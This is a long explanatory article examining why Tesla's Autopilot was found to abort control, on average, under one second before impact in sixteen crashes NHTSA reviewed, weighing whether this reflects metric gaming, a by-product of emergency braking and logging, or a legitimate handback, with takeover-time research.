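# Why driver assistance switches off less than a second before a crash: metric gaming or legitimate fallback

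## What NHTSA found and how it has been read

Autopilot, a Tesla driver-assistance system, steers the car and controls its speed while a human driver watches the road. In *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes*, dated 8 June 2022, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reviewed sixteen crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had run into emergency and road-maintenance vehicles. NHTSA reported that, on average, the system had "aborted vehicle control less than one second prior to the first impact", but did not explain why. Some people see the late switch-off as a trick that lets Tesla say its system was off when the car hit. Others see it as a by-product of the emergency, or as a reasonable return of control to the driver.

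Autopilot is Level 2 on the standard scale for driving automation. In an August letter to Tesla, NHTSA (2022) defined a Level 2 system as one that can control steering and speed together under some circumstances, while the driver stays "fully and continuously engaged". The driver is therefore the fallback at every moment, not only when the car alerts them to take over. Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which manages speed, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) defines Autopilot as both running at once. Tesla also sells FSD (Supervised), formerly FSD Beta, which also handles city streets but is still Level 2.

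Forward collision warning (FCW) alerts the driver to a likely crash ahead. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes the car when a crash is imminent. It works whether or not Autopilot is on, so the car can still brake automatically after Autopilot switches off.

Here, an abort means the system ends its own control of the car, whatever the trigger, and an override means the driver ends it by braking, steering or pressing the accelerator. A fatal crash in Texas in June 2026 was clearly an override. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) reports preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, that the driver pressed the accelerator of his Model 3 to 100 percent. That disabled Full Self-Driving (FSD), and the car was doing more than 70 mph when it hit a house and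 killed a woman inside. Drivers can be unsure what happened. The football coach Kyle Shanahan, who crashed his Model S in July 2026 after looking down for his phone, told reporters he did not know whether Autopilot had malfunctioned or he had "knocked it off", as DeMattia reported in *'It's Always Your Fault'*.

### The sixteen crashes

NHTSA opened its inquiry in August 2021 with eleven crashes, which it described in *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021). It later added six and dropped one, in Laguna Beach, because the struck vehicle was out of traffic with no lights on. The remaining sixteen crashes happened between January 2018 and January 2022, injuring fifteen people and killing one.

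All sixteen crashes happened on controlled-access highways, which traffic can enter and leave only by ramps. FCW activated in most of them just before impact, and AEB then intervened in about half. Where video existed, the scene ahead would have been visible to the driver for eight seconds on average. NHTSA also had forensic data for eleven of the crashes. None of those drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, although the car had registered hands on the steering wheel in every case.

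Autopilot also issues alerts when it judges that the driver is not engaged. Nine of the eleven cars gave no such alert until the last minute before the collision, and four of those nine gave none at all during the final spell of Autopilot use. (Elsewhere in the same document NHTSA counts only two drivers who received an alert within five minutes of the crash, which is hard to square with the other figure.)

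These findings made NHTSA worry about driver attention. Drivers seemed to be complying with Tesla's monitoring but were still not watching the road, so the agency upgraded its inquiry, which by then covered an estimated 830,000 cars, to find out whether Autopilot undermines the supervision it depends on. Bryant Walker Smith, a University of South Carolina law professor who studies automated vehicles, read it the same way, telling the Associated Press that the document all but declared Tesla's method of keeping drivers attentive a safety defect. The article that quoted him, *An investigation into 16 Tesla 'Autopilot' car crashes just got more serious* (Krisher, 2022), has one sentence on the late abort, and none of his quoted comments concern it.

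The 2022 document leaves large gaps in explaining why Autopilot switched off. NHTSA did not report what triggered the abort in any of the sixteen crashes, and it made no finding about motive. It gave the average time between abort and impact but not the spread. An average below one second could mean sixteen aborts at 0.9 seconds each, or fifteen at half a second and one at eight seconds, which averages 0.97. If Autopilot stayed on until impact in any of the crashes, NHTSA did not say whether it counted them as zeros in the average.

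NHTSA's statement that no driver took evasive action covers only the period from five to two seconds before impact. The system aborted, on average, in the final second, and NHTSA does not state in the document whether drivers braked or grabbed the wheel then. NHTSA also never defined "aborted". The word suggests that the system acted on its own, but the published facts do not rule out a late driver override in some of the sixteen crashes.

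The August letter could have narrowed this down. In it, NHTSA asked Tesla when FCW and AEB had acted in each crash on an enclosed list, how much AEB had slowed the car, and when the driver had steered, braked or accelerated. Combined with the time of the abort, those data would show what happened just before it. But NHTSA did not ask in the letter what caused the aborts. In the analysis that closed the investigation in 2024, it found a defect in how Autopilot kept drivers engaged and did not return to the abort interval.

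### Three readings

On the liability-shield reading, Tesla designed the late abort so that it could say the system was off at impact. Material for this reading appeared in the press within days. On 10 June 2022 Hetzner, in *Elon Musk's regulatory woes mount*, set NHTSA's finding beside Musk's frequent claim that crashes could not be Tesla's fault because its data invariably showed Autopilot inactive at the moment of collision. Harrison Dupré wrote in Futurism that the finding cast doubt on the "supposedly-exonerating crash reports" that Musk liked to circulate. Her headline, *Tesla Accused of Shutting Off Autopilot Moments Before Impact*, refers to an accusation, but the article names no accuser and NHTSA had made no such accusation. Both writers also omitted that the interval of under one second was an average, and presented it as something found in each of the sixteen crashes.

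The suspicion came back in March 2025, when the YouTuber Mark Rober drove a Tesla Model Y on Autopilot, at about 40 mph, into a wall painted to look like the road ahead. Tesla enthusiasts objected that Autopilot had not been on. Fred Lambert replied in Electrek's *Tesla fans expose Tesla's own shadiness in attempt to defend Autopilot crash* that the video showed it engaged until a fraction of a second before impact, and he called the late switch-off a "shady practice". CleanTechnica's *Tesla Stans Accidentally Highlight Shady AP Behavior* (2025) went further and suggested that the disengagements were "possibly with the intent of evading responsibility".

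There is a decent argument under the rhetoric. A switch-off half a second before impact gives the driver almost nothing to work with, so it is hard to see whom it helps on the road. It does help a company whose chief executive points to the state of the system at impact. Tesla also writes the software and can change it over a wireless connection, so if the behaviour lasted from the crashes of 2018 to the test of 2025, Tesla at least put up with it. (That it lasted rests, for the later date, on one video.)

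Tesla would gain less legal protection from Autopilot switching off before a crash than the gaming theory supposes. Hetzner himself observed that Tesla would be a difficult legal target in any case, since the driver of an assistance system is always liable. After a fatal Model X crash, Tesla blamed the driver, Mr. Huang, in a statement that Fortune (2018) printed in full, while acknowledging that he had engaged Autopilot at that location. It argued that he could only have crashed by not paying attention. If Tesla blames the driver even when Autopilot is on, it has less need for Autopilot to be off. Switching off might still help Tesla in public argument, where "Autopilot was off" is a much shorter defence than an explanation of Level 2 responsibility, but that is a smaller benefit than immunity in court.

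On the artifact reading, the late abort is a by-product of confused sensors, emergency braking, or a driver braking at the last moment. This would explain the timing, because anything triggered by the nearness of a crash happens just before it. FCW activated in most of the sixteen cases, and a startled driver who brakes or jerks the wheel ends Autopilot's control within the final second without anyone having planned it. AEB intervened in about half. If emergency braking cancels Autopilot, that alone could account for many of the aborts, though those in the remaining crashes would need another cause.

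Although Lambert calls the behavior shady, he leans toward this explanation in one passage. He writes that NHTSA's finding would suggest the system detected the collision too late and disengaged "instead of applying the brakes". That describes a perception failure and doesn't require a plan to avoid blame. He also judged from the video that automatic emergency braking had not activated in Rober's test, so it is a poor explanation for that switch-off. Tesla's representatives have attributed individual cases, such as the Texas crash, to driver input, and have sometimes been right. Nobody has published what triggered the switch-offs in the sixteen crashes of 2022.

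On the handback reading, the late abort is correct behaviour. A system that has lost track of what is in front of it should disengage rather than keep steering and accelerating on bad information. Level 2 requires a driver who is ready throughout, so the abort only withdraws help from someone who was already responsible. NHTSA's general position, as quoted by Krisher, gives this some support: every vehicle on sale requires the human driver "to be in control at all times".

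The clearest statement of the handback reading comes from a reader who rejects it, called Mike, in the top comment under Lambert's article on Electrek. He grants that returning control "makes sense" when an automated system meets circumstances beyond its ability, but says that doing so 500 milliseconds before certain impact looks more like an attempt to create legal confusion. The timing is the strongest objection to this reading. Hetzner took the short interval as a sign that the driver was not prepared to assume full control, and the eleven drivers with forensic data had done nothing while seconds remained. A defender can answer that a system cannot give back control before it detects that it is in difficulty. But then the real failure is that it detected the difficulty so late, and the handback is only a visible result of that failure.

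It would be useful to know whether engineers or safety researchers think a late abort suggests evasive design, but Hetzner, Harrison Dupré and Lambert don't quote any. The public argument has mostly been among journalists, Tesla's supporters and people in comment sections, and much of it is more confident than it should be.

### Purpose, effect and later use

Tesla is often accused of metric gaming, which means improving a number without improving what it measures, as when a hospital turns away its sickest patients to lower its death rate. In Tesla's case the number would be crashes per mile with Autopilot engaged. Tesla had claimed one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot engaged in the last quarter of 2022, against one per 1.4 million miles without it. A post in the Physics Forums thread *Tesla starts "full self-driving" beta test* pointed out that, on a strict reading of "engaged",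 the first figure would leave out a crash if Autopilot switched off moments before. Whether it does leave out such crashes depends on the attribution window, which is how long before impact Autopilot can switch off and still have the crash counted against it. Lambert gives that window as five seconds.

Gaming in the full sense requires intent, and the argument usually goes wrong by inferring intent from effect. If Tesla's engineers wrote the abort to make drivers look responsible, the evidence would be requirements, internal messages, code or testimony. If they wrote it for an ordinary engineering reason and the logs showed the human in control at impact, blame would still shift to the driver as a side effect. *My Self-Driving Car Crash* (2026), an article in The Atlantic by Raffi Krikorian, who crashed while using FSD, argues that Tesla's data-logging practices often place legal responsibility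 on drivers. That could be true whatever the engineers intended.

Anyone can cite a switch-off after a crash, whatever caused it. In 2016 a driver named Arianna Simpson complained that her Model S had failed to stop her from hitting the car in front. Fortune (2016) reported that Tesla answered with data showing she had tapped the brake before the crash, which deactivated Autopilot. Ten years later Musk objected that the Texas crash "makes no sense" as an FSD crash because FSD drives slowly through neighbourhoods, according to Audacy's *Feds open Tesla probe after fatal crash tied to autopilot*. In that case the NTSB's preliminary findings supported the company. Autopilot's defenders in the Rober affair had a much weaker case, because it had been driving until a fraction of a second before the car hit the wall. They were investors and fans with no say in how Tesla builds its software, so their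 use of the switch-off is not evidence of why it exists.

A crash in Fairfield, California, may restart the same argument. Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of Interstate 80 and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), investigators have not independently confirmed that FSD was active at impact, though the car's logs could show whether it was. If it was off, someone will still have to find out when it went off and what switched it off.

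## What makes a driver-assistance system switch off just before a crash

The *Autosteer* page of Tesla's current Model S owner's manual lists nine things that switch off Autopilot's lane steering. One is "An Automatic Emergency Braking event occurs". The other eight are the driver braking, taking over the steering, pressing a button on the wheel, shifting out of Drive, unbuckling, opening a door, going above 85 mph, and ignoring repeated reminders to hold the wheel.

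Tesla's *Autopilot Features* has the same entry for cruise control, and its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* has it for FSD. So when AEB activates, the car stops steering itself and cruise control stops managing its speed, while the emergency brakes work on their own. The 2018 Model 3 manual already included this rule for Autosteer, and the earliest of NHTSA's sixteen crashes happened that year.

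This published rule would switch Autopilot off shortly before some crashes regardless of what anyone at Tesla thought about blame, which gives the artifact reading a documented mechanism. We don't know whether the rule operated in the sixteen crashes, because NHTSA never published what triggered the shutoffs. The manuals are also vague about the order of events. "Cancels when" an AEB event occurs could mean that Autosteer disengages as the brakes come on, or a few tenths of a second later.

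### How long before impact emergency braking starts

AEB starts late by design. In Tesla's *Collision Avoidance Assist*, the company describes it as braking when a collision is "considered unavoidable", in order to make the impact less severe. (Elsewhere on the same page the threshold is a collision "considered imminent" or "considered likely", which are looser tests.)

A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, which it would cover in *v*/2*a* seconds at its original speed. For a car at 70 mph that can brake at 0.9 g, the distance is about 55 metres and the time is about 1.8 seconds. With less time than that, braking alone can't prevent a collision with a stationary truck, though swerving still might. Software that waits until a crash is unavoidable, when neither braking nor swerving would prevent it, has to wait even longer.

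42HOW (2021) analysed data that Tesla released after a crash and put the start of automatic emergency braking (AEB) at 1.2 seconds before the collision. The car slowed from about 75 km/h to about 48 km/h before it hit. If it braked evenly, it covered about 20 metres in that time. Without braking, it would have covered that distance in just under one second.

The log covers a single case and is useful only for the timing of automatic emergency braking (AEB), because the driver had already been braking for more than three seconds when AEB came on. If Autopilot had been engaged, that braking would have cancelled it long before AEB could.

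Tesla has given NHTSA better information. In an investigation that began in 2016 (PE16-007), the agency asked the company to describe "the sequence and timing of the cascade of events in an AEB activation". The answer is redacted in the public copy of Tesla's reply, as are the thresholds at which a driver's braking or steering overrides the system.

Still, NHTSA's average of less than one second could be consistent with Autopilot switching off when AEB starts. AEB intervened in about half of the sixteen crashes. Suppose it was exactly eight, and that Autopilot switched off as AEB started. The overall average is below one second whenever the average for these eight crashes and the average for the other eight add up to less than two seconds. If Autopilot switched off an average of 1.2 seconds before impact in the AEB crashes, as in the 42HOW log, the average for the others has to be below 0.8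 seconds. If drivers in those other crashes grabbed the wheel or hit the brake half a second before impact, the overall average would be 0.85 seconds.

So the average could be below one second even if no one meant to hide anything, as long as the intervals in the eight crashes without AEB were also short.

### Why Tesla might have written the rule

Tesla wrote the cancellation rule as well as the software, so a critic can still argue that Tesla chose the rule to make sure Autopilot was off at impact. Tying cancellation to the braking that comes just before impact would be one of the most effective ways to do that.

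NHTSA's Standing General Order, which requires companies to report crashes involving driver assistance, dates from 2021, so Tesla cannot have written the rule it printed in 2018 to get around that order. But the company was already answering complaints with its logs in 2016, as Arianna Simpson found, so it could have wanted to be able to say "it was off" before it wrote the rule.

There are also ordinary engineering reasons for the system to switch off. Cruise control maintains a set speed, while automatic emergency braking reduces speed as much as possible, so the software has to give one priority over the other. Tesla could have paused cruise control and resumed it afterwards, but few drivers would want a car to accelerate back to 70 mph by itself after an emergency stop.

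The case for releasing the steering is less obvious, since a car can brake hard and hold its lane at the same time. Tesla told NHTSA in its PE16-007 reply that it had designed AEB's interventions to minimise the risk of preventing the driver's "own evasive maneuver". NHTSA later found that Autosteer resists a driver who turns the wheel, so switching it off in an emergency would remove that resistance. This would be a sensible reason for the rule, but it is a guess, because Tesla did not make that connection in the legible parts of its reply.

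If Toyota, Honda, Subaru, Ford or GM also cancels cruise control when automatic emergency braking (AEB) fires, but publishes no crash rate for its system, it can't be doing so to improve a published statistic. Several such cases would suggest that engineers write this rule for other reasons, so Tesla's use of it would be almost no evidence that the company was gaming its crash figures. They would be weaker evidence against the wider suspicion about liability, because every carmaker can expect lawsuits after a crash and would rather the driver had been in control. Even if other carmakers cancel cruise control, it would still be unclear whether they also switch off lane steering during AEB, as Tesla does.

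NHTSA may already know what automatic emergency braking (AEB) does to cruise control and lane steering in other makers' cars. For the investigation it closed in 2024, it asked other makers of Level 2 systems for engineering specifics on "control authority", meaning who or what commands the car. In its published comparison, NHTSA doesn't mention AEB's effect on these functions, but it does report that most of the companies it queried learn about crashes mainly from customers who file claims, rather than from data the car transmits. Those companies would have less use for a carefully timed log entry than Tesla, which receives data from its cars over the air.

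Tesla's newest software can switch on, rather than off, just before a crash. According to Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving can now take over manual driving*, Tesla announced in September 2026 that FSD version 14.3.9 can turn itself on during manual driving and steer around an obstacle when a collision is imminent and automatic emergency braking may not be enough. Notebookcheck reported that the feature, Automatic Collision Evasion, works only on divided highways, below 85 mph, with no pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla says the feature may also engage if the driver seems to have switched FSD off by accident.

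A company determined to have its software off at every impact would not build this feature, since some of these manoeuvres will fail and the logs will record that FSD was running. (The top commenter on Electrek's article asks whether FSD will disconnect two seconds before impact in those cases.) But the feature is evidence about Tesla's priorities in 2026, and the software in NHTSA's sixteen crashes was at least four years older.

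### Braking, steering and the accelerator

When the driver brakes, both lane steering and cruise control switch off. If this happened just before a crash, it should be easy to find in the data as a brake-pedal signal followed by a change in Autopilot's state.

In practice, it may not be easy to tell from the log why the system switched off. Sanguinetti and Slavik (2024), in *Litigating autopilot products-liability cases against Tesla*, report that Tesla's cars log more than 2,000 data elements, most with a time stamp to the millisecond, but sample brake-pedal application only once a second. If a driver braked 0.4 seconds before impact, the log might show Autopilot switching off before the crash but not the braking that caused it.

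The two lawyers represent people who sue Tesla, and Tesla describes the recording method differently. The explanatory notes to Tesla's *Vehicle Data Report*, a summary that owners can get after a crash, list the brake pedal as an example of a signal that the car records whenever it changes. The method may vary between models or software versions. Until someone establishes which method the cars in the sixteen crashes used, a missing brake signal in the final second is weak evidence that the driver did nothing.

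If the driver instead turns the wheel hard enough, Autosteer cancels but cruise control keeps running, according to Tesla's 2018 Model 3 manual. By NHTSA's definition, Autopilot is then off, even though the car is still holding its set speed. A driver who nudged the wheel by accident could believe that the car was still steering. NHTSA found crashes that fit this description.

NHTSA tested Autopilot against other Level 2 systems and found that Autopilot resisted when drivers tried to adjust the steering, and that the attempt deactivated Autosteer. The other systems suspended lane centring while the driver steered, then resumed it automatically. NHTSA objected to Tesla's design because it "can discourage drivers' involvement in the driving task". A driver who has to switch Autosteer back on after every small correction learns to stop making corrections.

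The objection concerns attention, and NHTSA did not suggest that Tesla chose the design to shift blame. But the design does affect the crash record. If a driver swerves half a second before impact, a Tesla log records that Autosteer ended and the driver was steering. A car whose assistance suspends and resumes might log the same swerve as a brief pause in a system that was still on. Two identical crashes could then look different to an investigator who only checks whether assistance was on at impact.

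Tesla doesn't list pressing the accelerator among the actions that cancel Autosteer or FSD. The car speeds up, and Autosteer returns to its cruising speed when the driver lets go. While the pedal is pressed, Tesla warns, FSD "may not brake for obstacles". A driver pressing the accelerator can therefore crash while the system is on but not braking for what is ahead. The Texas crash of June 2026 fits this only roughly, because Engadget reported that the driver disabled FSD by pressing the pedal all the way down. Either a fully pressed pedal does cancel FSD and the manual omits this, or "disabled" is used loosely to mean "overrode".

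### Lost lanes, lost grip and broken parts

A system that doesn't detect a parked fire engine won't switch off because of it. According to Tesla's manual, Autosteer holds the set speed when it detects nothing ahead, so it would continue at that speed until it hit the fire engine. "Confused sensors" therefore doesn't fully explain why the system switches off so late. Something has to change just before the crash, such as the system finally detecting the obstacle or no longer being able to interpret the path ahead.

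Lane lines could be a source of such a change. Missing lines don't necessarily cancel Autosteer, because it can follow the path of the vehicle in front. But Tesla also says that when the system is "unable to steer", the car sounds a chime and displays "Take over immediately". Tesla doesn't include this warning in the cancel list or define the situations that trigger it. A large object that fills the camera's view and covers the lane could plausibly be one of them. This might explain what happened at Mark Rober's painted wall, where the picture of a road would look less like a road as the car got close, but nobody has published the log that would confirm it.

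Autopilot does switch itself off in normal driving. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 people who used Autopilot or FSD Beta. Some described "random disengagements", in which the system switched off and the driver didn't know why. The study listed only reasons that came up at least five times. The participants were volunteers from online Tesla communities, so the study can't establish how often this happens, and the drivers' accounts don't identify a cause. But the study does show that unexplained switch-offs also happen on trips that end normally, which is some evidence against the idea that Tesla reserves them for crashes.

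Loss of grip could also make the system switch off, particularly on wet roads. Stability control brakes individual wheels when a car starts to slide, and lane steering designed for a car with grip might well switch off then. But Tesla's lists of what cancels its driver assistance don't include stability control. NHTSA reviewed crashes in which Teslas lost traction with Autosteer in use and found that the cars generally left the lane almost immediately after losing lane centring, but it did not report what had ended the lane centring. Most of these cars ran off the road, whereas the sixteen crashes were frontal collisions, so a slide is unlikely to explain those.

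Cameras and computers can also fail. FSD disengages if something obscures a camera, and in 2018 Tesla warned Model 3 owners that a blocked radar sensor or camera would cancel cruise control. Tessie, a third-party site, describes two alerts for communication faults. The car records *DI_a141_dasMIA* when its drive controller stops receiving messages from the driver-assistance computer. It records *EPAS3S_a085_canBusOff* when the power-steering unit loses its network connection, after which the unit may reject Autopilot's steering requests. Tessie gives both alerts a live incidence rate below 0.01 percent.

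A random fault is a poor explanation for repeated shutoffs just before a crash. If a part fails at a random moment in a twenty-minute drive, the chance that it fails in the final second is one in 1,200. For this to happen repeatedly, the fault would have to be connected to the crash. Low sun or emergency lights could connect the two by blinding a camera, but they would usually blind it some seconds earlier.

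### Errors in the recording

Some apparent switch-offs might not have happened before the crash. A Tesla samples certain signals at fixed intervals, and Tesla cautions that its logs may not capture an entire event. Suppose a car records the state of Autopilot once a second, and the crash cuts the power before the next reading. The last "on" reading will then come up to a second before impact. Anyone who treats that reading as the moment of switch-off will conclude that Autopilot switched off before every such crash, by an average of half a second, even though it ran until the car hit.

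That is close to NHTSA's finding, but there are reasons to doubt that it is the explanation. NHTSA wrote that Autopilot "aborted", which suggests that the logs held a change of state and not just a gap. Most signals also carry millisecond time stamps, according to Sanguinetti and Slavik, although a time stamp shows only when the car took a reading, not how much time passed before the next one. NHTSA could settle the matter by publishing the sampling interval for the Autopilot state.

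Investigators can also get the order of events wrong when they combine data from two recorders. The event data recorder (EDR), which is part of the airbag control module, doesn't necessarily sample at the same moments as the car's main log. Tesla says that values from the two may disagree for this reason alone. The airbag module also starts its crash calculations only when the forces pass a set threshold, slightly after first contact. If first contact disables a sensor and Autopilot stops, a log that treats the threshold as the moment of impact could show Autopilot switching off just before the crash. The error would probably be a small fraction of a second, too small to explain an interval of 0.9 seconds but large enough to matter for one of 0.1 seconds.

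The table below lists the traces each trigger should leave. These are inferences from the manuals and from Tesla's definitions of its log terms.

| Trigger | In Tesla's cancel lists? | What the log should contain | What the car's speed does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver brakes | Yes | Brake pedal pressed, then lane steering and cruise control both end | Falls as hard as the driver brakes |
| Driver steers | Yes | Steering torque rises, then Autosteer ends while cruise control stays active | Cruise control holds the set speed |
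| Driver accelerates | No | Accelerator position rises while the system stays active | Rises, and the car may not brake for obstacles |
| AEB fires | Yes | AEB active with no earlier pedal press, then lane steering and cruise control both end | Falls sharply |
| Tyres lose grip | No | Stability control active, wheel speeds that disagree | Depends on the slide |
| System cannot find a path | As "unable to steer", outside the list | Take-over warning with no driver input or AEB before it | Falls gently if cruise control also ends |
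| Camera or computer fault | Yes for FSD, and for cruise control in 2018 | A fault code, then the feature becomes unavailable | Falls gently |
| Recording error | Not applicable | Last active reading before impact, missing readings after it | No real change before impact |

Outsiders would struggle to apply this. Sanguinetti and Slavik write that in a lawsuit Tesla often hands over fewer than 100 of its 2,000 data elements, chooses different ones from case to case, and gives the software's variable names without definitions. Owners who ask for their own logs get more than 200 elements with explanations, if the data reached Tesla's servers. The upload stops when an airbag deploys, so after the worst crashes somebody may have to pull a memory card out of the dashboard to get the data.

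### What the names of the states can prove

A software state named "aborted" would not prove that Tesla planned to escape liability, though NHTSA's use of the word has encouraged people to look for one in Tesla's software. Tesla's FSD manual uses the term openly. It lists "Self-Driving is Aborting" as the message for a situation in which the system can't steer, and it also says FSD "aborts or is unavailable" if the driver turns the headlights off, which is clearly not an attempt to escape liability.

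Separate "aborting" and "aborted" states in the internal data would look just as innocent. The car's computers exchange messages over a network called the CAN bus, and hobbyists have worked out what many of these messages mean. joshwardell's *DBC file for Tesla Model 3 and Model Y CAN messages* is one public decoding. Such a file can name a number on the network, but it can't show what made the number change or why an engineer wanted the state to exist.

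The documentation of Eclipse Leda, an open-source project for vehicle software, includes a signal specification that gives Level 2 systems a "DISENGAGING" state between on and off. The stated reason is that many of these systems warn the driver shortly before they reach their limits. This fits the interpretation that the system is handing control back to the driver, and the project's developers have no stake in Tesla's crash rate.

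Two such states could still be very useful for measuring time. If a log shows "aborting" 2.5 seconds before impact and "aborted" 0.8 seconds before, the driver may have had 1.7 seconds of warning that counting from "aborted" would leave out. NHTSA didn't say which moment it used. Tesla's own data report also includes "Standby", which Tesla defines as a feature that the driver could enable but hasn't, and "Unavailable", one that the driver can't enable because of the car's condition or the driving conditions. A driver's tap on the brake should normally lead to "Standby", and a blinded camera to "Unavailable". "SNA", for "signal not available", is common after a crash and may only mean that the collision broke something.

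A plain "Off" is the least informative state that crash data can record. *Hans Von Ohain Killed in Crash By Driving Drunk, Argues Tesla* reports that, in the lawsuit over Von Ohain's death, crash data showed Autopilot going from "Active" to "Off" at 35 mph, ten minutes before the fatal crash. Tesla told the court that the EDR "definitively proved" Autopilot was not engaged at the time of the accident. Tesla could reasonably rely on the state at impact because Autopilot had been off for ten minutes, but if it had switched off half a second before the crash, "Off" would be very weak evidence of who had been driving.

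### What the car does after it switches off

The car's speed after the switch-off depends on the trigger. If AEB caused the switch-off, the brakes stay on. According to an older Tesla manual for the Model X, though, AEB that began at 56 mph released the brakes once it had cut the speed to 26 mph. At the braking rate in the 42HOW log, about 0.62 g, losing those 30 mph takes around 2.2 seconds, so AEB that starts one second before impact would still be braking when the car hits.

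A driver can cancel automatic emergency braking (AEB) by accident. Tesla says AEB stops when the driver turns the wheel sharply, presses the accelerator hard, or presses and releases the brake pedal. The software treats these inputs as deliberate, but a startled driver may make any of them without intending to override the braking. AEB also stops if the car no longer detects the obstacle, so a system that detects it only intermittently could brake and then release the brakes.

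When Autosteer cancels and automatic emergency braking (AEB) doesn't activate, the car slows by regenerative braking, as it does when a driver lifts a foot off the accelerator. Regenerative braking uses the motor as a generator, and it makes little difference to the car's speed in the last second before a highway crash. If the driver cancelled Autosteer by turning the wheel, the car may not brake this way, because cruise control is still running.

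Tesla's manuals are less clear about the steering. The instruction to "take over steering immediately" implies that the car is about to stop steering or already has. But InsideEVs describes a crash in which Autopilot had in theory disengaged 40 seconds earlier, yet the car kept steering within its lane, with the accelerator still pressed, while prompting the driver to take control. InsideEVs explained that the system stops steering only after the driver puts some force on the wheel. It also suggested that a forward collision warning had caused the disengagement, but according to Tesla's current manual, that warning only alerts the driver. If the account of the steering is right, Autopilot can be "disengaged" in one sense while still keeping the car in its lane.

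The driver gets several signals at nearly the same time. The forward collision warning sounds a chime and colours the vehicle ahead red on the screen. When AEB fires, the car chimes again and displays the message "Emergency braking in progress", and the brake pedal drops abruptly. Autosteer also chimes as it cancels, and its blue steering-wheel icon turns grey or disappears. If AEB begins about a second before impact, the AEB and Autosteer signals all arrive within that second. Only the icon change shows specifically that Autosteer is off, and it is the easiest signal to miss.

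## What a driver or a car can still do in the last second

Alerts in the last second are useful only if the driver has time to act on them. The handback interpretation is that Autopilot returns control to someone who can use it. Whether that interpretation holds depends on how quickly people take over and how much speed a car can lose before impact.

### How long drivers need to take over

Researchers measure takeover time from a stimulus, such as an alert or a hazard coming into view, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) covers 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average was 2.72 seconds overall, 2.14 seconds in the Level 2 experiments and 2.25 seconds in urgent situations, which mostly meant eight seconds or less to a collision. NHTSA found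 that driver assistance switched off, on average, less than one second before a crash, which is less than half the shortest of these averages.

Some people are much faster. The lowest average in the collection was 0.69 seconds. In one experiment, participants braked after 0.87 seconds, but they only had to respond to a conspicuous red stop sign.

Holding a phone or other device added an average of 1.33 seconds to takeover time. People who had already taken over once in an experiment were a second faster the next time, but few drivers have had that practice before a real emergency. Drivers took over 1.41 seconds faster after alerts with sound or vibration than after purely visual ones (five or fewer studies tested each of these), so Tesla's chimes should help.

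These numbers may not apply directly to Autopilot. Almost all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car. Zhang and colleagues also left out experiments in which participants had to keep a hand on the wheel. Tesla requires this, and the logs registered it in all eleven of NHTSA's crashes with forensic data. Drivers with a hand already on the wheel might steer sooner, though they'd still have to notice the hazard and move a foot to the brake. But Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warned that some participants could have taken much longer than the averages, and that the analysis measured how soon people took over, not how well.

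A driver can start reacting before the abort, in response to a collision warning or the sight of the hazard. If a warning sounds two seconds before impact and Autopilot aborts at 0.8 seconds, the driver has two seconds to react. NHTSA didn't publish the warning times for its sixteen crashes, and the time from abort to impact is a poor measure of how much warning drivers had unless the switch-off was the first sign of trouble. Some failures come with no alert, and *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, a review of takeover research, lists these "silent failures" among the factors that significantly change takeover time.

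Recent experiments usually give drivers far more than a second to take over. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a simulator study at Delft University of Technology, participants did a memory task while the car drove itself, and the request to take over came seven seconds before a crash site. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) gave 37 participants 4, 8 or 12 seconds. Neither experiment tested a Level 2 system, since participants were free to do something else until the takeover request. But they show how much warning researchers consider realistic for a distracted driver, and a distracted Autopilot driver is in much the same position, even if the driver isn't permitted to be distracted.

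*碰撞前10米辅助驾驶“消失”，接管窗口再引争议* (黄, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes simulator tests by the team of Zhu Xichan, a former professor at Tongji University. On average, the system's alert came 1.7 seconds before the crash, but drivers needed 2.3 seconds to recognise it and take over effectively.

The 2.3 seconds is close to the 2.25 that Zhang and colleagues found for urgent situations. The 1.7 seconds is harder to interpret. A simulator can measure how long drivers take, but the experimenters choose the time from alert to crash, unless they copied it from real crashes. The article quotes Zhu from an earlier interview and gives no paper, sample size or scenario, so the figures are best treated as an expert's claim that agrees with better-documented work.

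### Takeovers on real roads

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) gathered 16,446 takeovers of Level 2 systems by 364 drivers in ordinary traffic. The recordings came from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that can also log what a car's factory system does. Factory systems account for about two-thirds of the recordings. The researchers checked video and signals by hand and kept 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car, with no turn, lane change or red light to explain the intervention.

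Where drivers braked or steered, they started before the system disengaged in 65.6 percent of cases. The median gap was 0.08 seconds. So in ordinary driving, the system commonly switches off just after the driver acts. Under the artifact reading, the same would be true of some of the sixteen crashes.

The danger often kept growing after the system disengaged. Wang and Zhou measured time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. Among 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead, 78.5 percent reached a lower time to collision in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement, by which time a car whose system aborts less than one second before impact would have crashed.

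That 1.2 seconds is the lowest point of an average curve and, as Wang and Zhou point out, not a reaction time. Part of the delay is physical, because time to collision starts to recover only when the car is slowing, relative to the vehicle ahead, at more than *c*²/*s*, where *c* is the closing speed and *s* the gap. For a car doing 65 mph (29 m/s) at 29 metres from a parked truck, that comes to 29 m/s², or about 3 g, which is far harder than any ordinary car can brake.

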